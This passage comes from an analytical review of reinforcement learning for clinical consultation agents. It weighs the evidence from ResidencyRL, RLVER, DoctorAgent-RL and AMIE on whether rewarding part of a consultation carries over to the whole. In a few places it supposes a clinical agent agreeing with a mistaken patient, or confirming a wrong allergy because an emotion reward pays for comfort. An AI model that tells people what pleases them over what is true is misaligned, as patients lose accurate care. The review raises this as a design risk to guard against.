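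Developers who reward an agent's manner still need to check its facts. Including an accuracy score in the same reward discourages the agent from agreeing with a mistaken patient, and a veto for factual errors discourages it more strongly, but neither helps if the training cases include no mistaken patients.

### Rewarding a simulated person's feelings

A developer could also reward the listener's reaction instead of the agent's style. *RLVER* (2025) does this with a simulated user whose emotions determine the reward. In Wendi's case, the agent would get a higher reward if its messages left the simulated Wendi feeling better, whether through a sympathetic phrase or a question that showed it had understood the problem.

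This is closer to measuring whether a patient feels understood. It could also discourage stock sympathy, if the simulated user responds less well when it is repeated. *RLVER* reports that a medium-sized model trained this way matched much larger commercial models on the Sentient Benchmark, a test of empathetic conversation, and kept its strong general reasoning. The training needed no costly human annotation.

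The paper calls the emotion rewards "verifiable" because they come from a simulator that behaves consistently. Consistency makes a reward harder to earn by luck, but it does not make the simulated emotions realistic. A simulator could score a particular phrase as comforting every time, even if most patients would find it irritating. Researchers would still have to compare the simulator's reactions with those of real people, and this comparison matters more because the training uses no human annotation.

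Even an accurate simulation of a patient's feelings would not be enough to guide a clinical agent. If Wendi feels relieved when the agent wrongly confirms that she has an allergy, an emotion reward would reinforce the mistake. She may feel worse when the agent sends her to an emergency department, even though she needs to go. *RLVER* found that general reasoning survived, which is encouraging, but a model can reason well and still give in to a worried person. A clinical version would also need to reward the correct decision, and perhaps measure how Wendi feels after the agent has explained it.

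## Whether training on part of a consultation carries over to the whole

Suppose a developer rewards an agent only for questioning patients well, and it learns to ask Wendi for the name of her pill. Having the name may be enough to improve the agent's plan. But the agent may still fail to stop the drug, because no reward depended on the plan. An experiment could show which happens.

### The decisive experiment

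Researchers would start with one base model and train three copies of it on the same cases, with the same simulated patients:

- a questioning agent, with a reward for history-taking only;
- a parts agent, which practises history-taking, diagnosis, planning and note-writing as separate tasks, each with its own reward;
- an encounter agent, which practises complete consultations and gets one reward at the end.

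All three agents and the base model would then conduct complete encounters with new patients. If the questioning agent wrote better plans than the base model, its training in questioning would have carried over to planning. If the parts agent did as well as the encounter agent, developers could divide the work without losing performance. If the encounter agent did clearly better, the case for a broad reward would be much stronger.

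The agent trained on parts of a consultation and the agent trained on whole consultations would need rewards that score the same qualities. If only one reward penalized missed red flags, for example, a difference in safety could come from that penalty rather than from how much of the consultation each agent trained on. ResidencyRL's 26 marks would suit this comparison because a developer could give the intake marks after the history and the management marks after the plan.

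The agents should also get equal amounts of computation, rather than equal numbers of cases. A complete encounter in ResidencyRL takes about 52 steps. If practising the history alone took 26, the same amount of computation would allow twice as many rollouts. The main practical advantage of narrow training is that each rollout needs less computation, and a comparison at equal numbers of cases would ignore this advantage.

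Finally, the test should include marks that depend on more than one stage, such as whether the plan acts on what the agent learned from the history. Without them, an agent trained on parts could score well on the history and the plan even if the two didn't fit together. Physicians should do at least some of the marking, since an LLM judge that supplied a training reward may favour the agent trained on that reward.

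Liévin and colleagues do not report such a comparison, and neither does Feng, Wang and colleagues' longer paper on DoctorAgent-RL, *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The evidence on whether training on part of a consultation carries over to the whole is therefore indirect, and the largest body of it comes from ResidencyRL.

### Results in ResidencyRL's own simulator

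Liévin and colleagues compare their trained agent with its base model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. They began with 200 ordinary and 200 adversarial cases from the process that produced the training cases, scored by the training judge:

| Measure | Ordinary, base model | Ordinary, trained | Adversarial, base model | Adversarial, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good list of diagnoses, including the correct one | 86.4% | 88.4% | 81.0% | 88.0% |
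| Overall management (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 4.52 | 3.94 | 4.51 |
| Social and lifestyle history (1 to 5) | 1.31 | 2.64 | 1.57 | 2.67 |
| Exposure history (1 to 5) | 2.27 | 3.39 | 3.73 | 4.40 |

Diagnosis improved the least. Its two-point gain on ordinary cases is well within the margin of error, and the evidence for its seven-point gain on adversarial cases is borderline. Management improved by more than half a point on both sets, too much to attribute to chance. The largest gain was in social and lifestyle history, which the base model hardly asked about.

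The adversarial cases also show how often each agent made a dangerous mistake:

| Mistake | Base model | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a critical screening question | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| Missed a red flag | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Took an action that the case file rules out | 21.5% | 16.5% |
| Set the urgency too low | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The trained agent missed a red flag in 63 cases, against 91 for the base model. This is a substantial improvement, but the agent still missed a red flag in nearly a third of cases, so Liévin and colleagues go too far in calling it "rigorous mitigation of premature closure". These patients were difficult by design, so the rate would presumably be lower in an ordinary clinic. The fall in ruled-out actions, from 43 cases to 33, could be due to chance.

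Training did not reduce under-triage (setting the urgency too low), although the reward deducts 3 points for it, as much as for missing a red flag. The mistake may be too rare for GRPO to correct. If 4% of rollouts contain it and the rollouts are independent, about 85% of groups of four have no under-triaged rollout to compare with the others.

The judge's marks for urgency are also inconsistent. The judge gave the trained agent at least 4 out of 5 for urgency in 96.5% of the adversarial cases, or all but seven. But the safety check flagged nine cases for dangerously low urgency, so at least two of them must also have received a mark of 4 or more.

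### Return visits and cancer care

AMIE Mx is a harder test of whether the agent's skills carry over. It has 120 cases, each with three visits, and the agent has to follow up on earlier treatment, read test results and adjust the plan. ResidencyRL's training included none of this. A language model marks the agent in six categories, partly against clinical guidelines:

| Category | Base model | Trained agent | Difference in points (95% interval) |
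|---|---|---|---|
| Management reasoning | 80.1% | 88.4% | +8.3 (7.3 to 9.4) |
| Patient communication | 83.7% | 92.2% | +8.5 (7.3 to 9.7) |
| Clinical skills | 79.6% | 84.8% | +5.3 (4.3 to 6.3) |
| Precision and memory of earlier visits | 90.0% | 92.7% | +2.6 (0.6 to 4.6) |
| Guideline adherence | 84.2% | 86.7% | +2.5 (0.5 to 4.5) |
| Diagnosis and management | 90.4% | 90.7% | +0.3 (−0.7 to 1.3) |

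Liévin and colleagues write that the agent did better in all six categories, but the difference in the last one, which covers diagnosis and management, is indistinguishable from zero. Diagnosis and management carry the most weight in ResidencyRL's reward. The base model already scored 90% in that category, which left less room to improve. The agent did improve at related skills that count towards management reasoning, such as monitoring an illness and adjusting treatment.

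The trained agent's lead also lasted beyond the first visit. The trained agent averaged 89.3%, 89.3% and 89.1% over the three visits, while the base model averaged 85.0%, 85.3% and 83.7%. The lead was largest at the third visit, whereas it should have shrunk if training on single visits had helped only with first consultations.

This result complicates the argument for broad rewards. Training on single visits improved the agent's care over three visits, so a reward for questioning alone might also improve the plan. But a single visit in ResidencyRL already includes questioning, diagnosis and planning, so the agent practised every kind of decision it needed later except the use of new results. An agent trained only to ask questions would never have practised writing a plan.

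For the next test, on cancer care, oncologists wrote 300 cases in which a patient consults a specialist. The agent could read the referring doctor's findings before questioning the patient. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the trained agent and the base model against specialists' plans. The trained agent scored higher in 42.9% of cases and the base model in 18.6%, with ties in the rest. The trained agent's clearest advantage was in completeness, where it scored higher in 34.8% of cases and lower in 10.5%. For safety and triage, it scored higher in 11.1% and lower in 6.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the other 82% were ties.

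Board-certified oncologists also compared the two agents in 100 of these cases without knowing which was which. Their impression was that the trained agent took more targeted histories and recognized red flags earlier. Liévin and colleagues don't report how often the oncologists preferred each agent.

### Transfer to AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD

AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD have their own cases and simulated patients, and they mark only the diagnosis. The results, in percentages of correct diagnoses, were these:

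| Test | Base model | Trained agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, exam-style cases | 81.4 | 85.6 | +4.2 |
| AgentClinic, cases from hospital records | 53.5 | 60.0 | +6.5 |
| CRAFT-MD, conversation, free answer | 58.1 | 62.8 | +4.7 |
| CRAFT-MD, written case, free answer | 81.3 | 84.5 | +3.2 |
| CRAFT-MD, conversation, multiple choice | 82.4 | 84.0 | +1.6 |
| CRAFT-MD, summary of the conversation, multiple choice | 83.5 | 84.7 | +1.2 |
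| CRAFT-MD, written case, multiple choice | 94.2 | 93.7 | −0.5 |

The AgentClinic gains are 9 more correct diagnoses out of 215 and 13 more out of 200. Neither gain is statistically significant (p = 0.176 and p = 0.079). On the hospital cases, the trained agent's consultations were also longer, at an average of 15.8 turns against 11.2.

Liévin and colleagues say that none of the CRAFT-MD differences is significant either. They may be too cautious about the free answers. The published intervals imply a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points on the 4.7-point gain, so the gain would be significant unless their test was stricter than this rough calculation.

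The cause of the gains is less clear. Much of the improvement may come from interpreting the facts better once the agent has them, because the agent gained 3.2 points even on the written cases, which supply every fact in advance. Liévin and colleagues note that the gains are largest when the agent has to gather information for itself, and they take this as a sign that it learned transferable questioning skills. But the gain in conversation was only 1.5 points larger than on the written cases, a difference far too small to measure reliably with the number of cases tested.

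### What the physicians preferred

The strongest evidence for ResidencyRL is the blinded comparison of 97 cases. Board-certified physicians preferred the trained agent overall in 85 (87.6%) and the base model in 10, and had no preference in two. Both agents used the expert-tuned prompts and tools described earlier, so training improved on a setup that was already good.

Besides the information gathering and empathy covered earlier, the physicians judged several other qualities:

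| Quality | Trained agent preferred | Tie | Base model preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the plan | 42.3% | 54.6% | 3.1% |
| Naturalness and conversational tone | 47.4% | 49.5% | 3.1% |

The physicians also preferred the trained agent's management plan in 75.3% of cases and its diagnostic assessment in 66.0%. On factual accuracy, 77.3% of the comparisons were ties, with no significant difference overall. On safety, Liévin and colleagues report that the physicians preferred the trained agent or called a tie in 96.9% of cases, but more than half of these comparisons were ties.

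The physicians' opinion of the diagnoses also shows a limit of automated scoring. In most of the cases they reviewed, the physicians preferred one model's diagnosis to the other's. But when a language model scored diagnosis on the full set of 299 cases, the base model averaged 4.98 out of 5 and the trained agent 5.00. Both scores were too close to the maximum to reflect the difference the physicians saw.

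### Why a better agent does not settle the question of scope

All of these comparisons are between a trained agent and an untrained one, and they show that training on complete encounters helps. Liévin and colleagues did not train an agent with a narrower reward, so the comparisons can't show that narrower training would have failed.

The trained agent had advantages over the base model besides the scope of its reward, including practice on thousands of difficult cases and heavy penalties for dangerous mistakes. A developer might get much of the same improvement by training each stage separately with the same cases, marks and penalties.

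Physicians preferred the trained agent most clearly for its information gathering, and its largest gain in the simulator was in social history. Both belong to history-taking, so a reward for history-taking alone could have encouraged them. That makes them particularly weak evidence about how much of a consultation training needs to cover. The gains in management are more relevant, because a good plan depends on the history. But a developer could also train an agent on management alone, by having it write plans from finished transcripts.

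Evidence for the broad reward would have to come from decisions that connect the stages of a consultation. In Wendi's case, two such decisions are whether to stop asking questions once the agent knows about the lisinopril, and whether to then discontinue the drug in the plan. ResidencyRL reports cases where the agent made such decisions well, but it does not measure how often a narrowly trained agent would make them badly.

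Liévin and colleagues rule out the possibility that the agent improved only by talking longer. The trained agent averaged 19.9 turns, compared with 16.8 for the base model. With the best example consultations in its prompt, the base model averaged 22.3 turns but still scored lower than the trained agent. Training taught the agent to use its questions better, but training with a narrower reward might have had the same effect.

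### How narrowly trained agents do on other tests

If narrow training carries over badly, narrowly trained agents should do poorly on tests that ask for something else. DoctorAgent-RL looks like an example. Its reward covers questions, a diagnosis and a recommendation, and Lai and colleagues tested it alongside their own agent:

| Model | HealthBench | MAQuE accuracy | MAQuE coverage | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
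| DoctorAgent-RL, trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.8 | 50 | 35.4 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, without medical training by Lai and colleagues | 25.1 | 49 | 33.5 | 63.5 |
| Doctor-R1, trained from Qwen3-8B | 36.3 | 60 | 38.5 | 83.5 |

DoctorAgent-RL scores more than 20 points below Doctor-R1 on HealthBench. Its reward is narrower, but the two agents also started from different models. Qwen3-8B, which Lai and colleagues trained to make Doctor-R1, already scored more than nine points above DoctorAgent-RL before that training, so nearly half of the gap does not come from Doctor-R1's reward.

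This comparison lacks the score of DoctorAgent-RL's base model, which is needed to isolate the effect of training. Feng and colleagues tested both models under identical conditions on HealthBench and report that DoctorAgent-RL scored 22.3%, a substantial improvement over its base model. Their result suggests that training on consultations with a fairly narrow reward can carry over to a different kind of test.

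The size of the benefit is uncertain because the same agent scored 15.8 in one laboratory and 22.3 in another. The two teams may have prompted it differently or tested it on different cases. Feng and colleagues rank their agent first among the small open models they compared, using some scores from Lai and colleagues. UltraMedical-8B, a small model in Lai and colleagues' earlier comparison, scored 22.2, so the agent's lead may be only 0.1 points.

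One result does suggest that questioning skills carried over poorly. Part of HealthBench tests whether a model seeks missing context, which should suit an agent trained to ask questions. In tests by Lai and colleagues, DoctorAgent-RL scored only 8.2 on that part, half of Qwen3-8B's 16.4. The agent may have learned when to ask the next question in its own simulator without learning to recognize missing information elsewhere. However, it also learned to ask a single question in a fixed format, and HealthBench grades one reply against many criteria, so a sensible but brief question could lose most of the marks. Several theme scores in the same table also look unreliable.

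MAQuE is closer to DoctorAgent-RL's training because the agent questions a simulated patient over several rounds. DoctorAgent-RL slightly outscored Qwen3-8B there on accuracy and coverage, although Qwen3-8B did better on HealthBench and MedQA. These results are consistent with DoctorAgent-RL's training having improved consultations more than other medical tasks, but differences of one or two points are too small to establish this.

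Feng and colleagues also had human evaluators score 100 consultations without knowing which model had produced them. DoctorAgent-RL scored highest for diagnostic accuracy, question quality and information coverage, but not for the reasonableness of its recommendations. When the agent had more turns, its scores rose quickly at first and then levelled off, and its diagnosis score was always higher than its recommendation score. They explain that more questions can confirm a diagnosis, while a recommendation depends more on medical knowledge. If so, even an agent that takes an excellent history may need separate training to write a good plan.

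DiagAgent shows that a narrow skill can carry over to unfamiliar cases. Qiu and colleagues tested it on cases from sources it had not trained on, including published case reports, and graded it against criteria that physicians had written. It scored 50.3, compared with 39.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. But the task was still to order tests and name a diagnosis, so the result doesn't show that the agent could also question patients or treat them.

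Skills may not carry over even within one sub-task, since rewarding DiagAgent only for the diagnosis did not improve its choice of tests. Baichuan-M3's segmented training avoids part of this problem by rewarding each stage, but its developers did not compare this with using a single reward for the same consultation.

This evidence suggests that an agent may not acquire a skill that its reward leaves out, so a developer who wants good plans should probably reward plans. It doesn't show that the plan and the questions have to share one reward.

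### What a "complete" encounter leaves out

ResidencyRL's reward covers more of a consultation than its rivals' rewards do, but the consultation itself is incomplete. Some of the missing parts appear in the later tests:

| Missing from ResidencyRL's training | Where it appears in the tests |
|---|---|
| Test results | AgentClinic and AMIE Mx |
| Physical examination | Oncology cases, as another doctor's written findings |
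| Return visits | AMIE Mx |
| The patient's actual outcome | Nowhere |

The agent trains without test results, so it never practises revising a diagnosis that a result contradicts. Its gains on AMIE Mx suggest that it can still use later results reasonably well, perhaps because the base model already could.

Wendi's physical examination would include listening to her breathing and looking inside her mouth, which an agent cannot do over text chat. The agent has to rely on her saying that her tongue is fine, while a doctor in the room might notice a hoarse voice or swelling that she had missed. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation also leaves out tone of voice, facial expressions and medical images.

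The lack of patient outcomes is a deeper problem. After the agent sends Wendi to an emergency department, the encounter ends and a judge compares the plan with her case file. The simulator doesn't model whether she goes, whether the swelling subsides or whether her new blood pressure drug suits her. If the judge overvalues a treatment, the agent will learn to recommend it, and the simulation won't show any patient getting worse as a result.

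The encounters are also shorter than real visits to a doctor, which average about 150 spoken turns according to Liévin and colleagues. Many of those turns are probably brief, though, and a text chat needs fewer. All the simulated patients in training speak English and live in the United States.

Narrower training has these omissions too, although DiagAgent does practise with test results. The omissions still weaken any claim that ResidencyRL has tested training on a whole consultation rather than on a larger part of one.

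### Tests with real patients

In a small test with real patients, Feng and colleagues recruited 20 people, from their 20s to their 80s, to consult DoctorAgent-RL online about their own health problems. The problems covered 15 common kinds of disease. Professional evaluators scored the conversations, and the agent's diagnosis exactly matched the reference in 70% of cases.

That is 14 of 20 patients, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The result is encouraging for a seven-billion-parameter model, but Feng and colleagues overstate it when they say the agent has bridged the gap between simulation and reality. The test had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the base model or a different reward would have done as well.

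Feng and colleagues also found little difference in the agent's performance between diseases included in its training and diseases that were not. They take this as evidence of transferable clinical reasoning. But a comparison of twenty patients divided into two groups could miss a large difference, and the base model may already have learned about common diseases.

A larger study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), tested AMIE with 100 adults at a primary care clinic in Boston. The patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a clinician. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it if it became unsafe, but never had to.

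Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers took the final diagnosis from each patient's medical record. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and ranked it among the top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know the source of each plan rated AMIE's and the clinicians' plans as similarly appropriate and safe, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective.

The comparison with the clinicians was not entirely independent, because they received AMIE's conversation and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. AMIE may therefore have influenced both their plans and the final diagnosis in the record. The clinicians could also examine patients who came in person, which gave them an advantage.

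The study also covered a fairly low-risk group of patients. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. ResidencyRL's adversarial cases focus on such dangers. AMIE also wrote management plans, but neither patients nor clinicians saw them, so the study did not test what happens when someone follows one.

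This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro without any medical fine-tuning. Brodeur and colleagues instead used prompts to guide it through five phases, from the opening questions to the final discussion, and improved the prompts with the help of clinicians and simulated conversations. Its results are therefore not direct evidence about training with either a narrow or a broad reward.

They do show that a strong general model with a careful workflow can take a useful history from real patients, so the decisive experiment should include such an agent for comparison. Otherwise, researchers might credit training on complete encounters with an improvement that better prompts could provide. The physicians' comparison of ResidencyRL partly addressed this, because both agents used an expert-tuned workflow and the trained one still did better. But Liévin and colleagues tested their agent only with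 simulated patients, and they say it still needs examinations with human actors and prospective studies in clinics.
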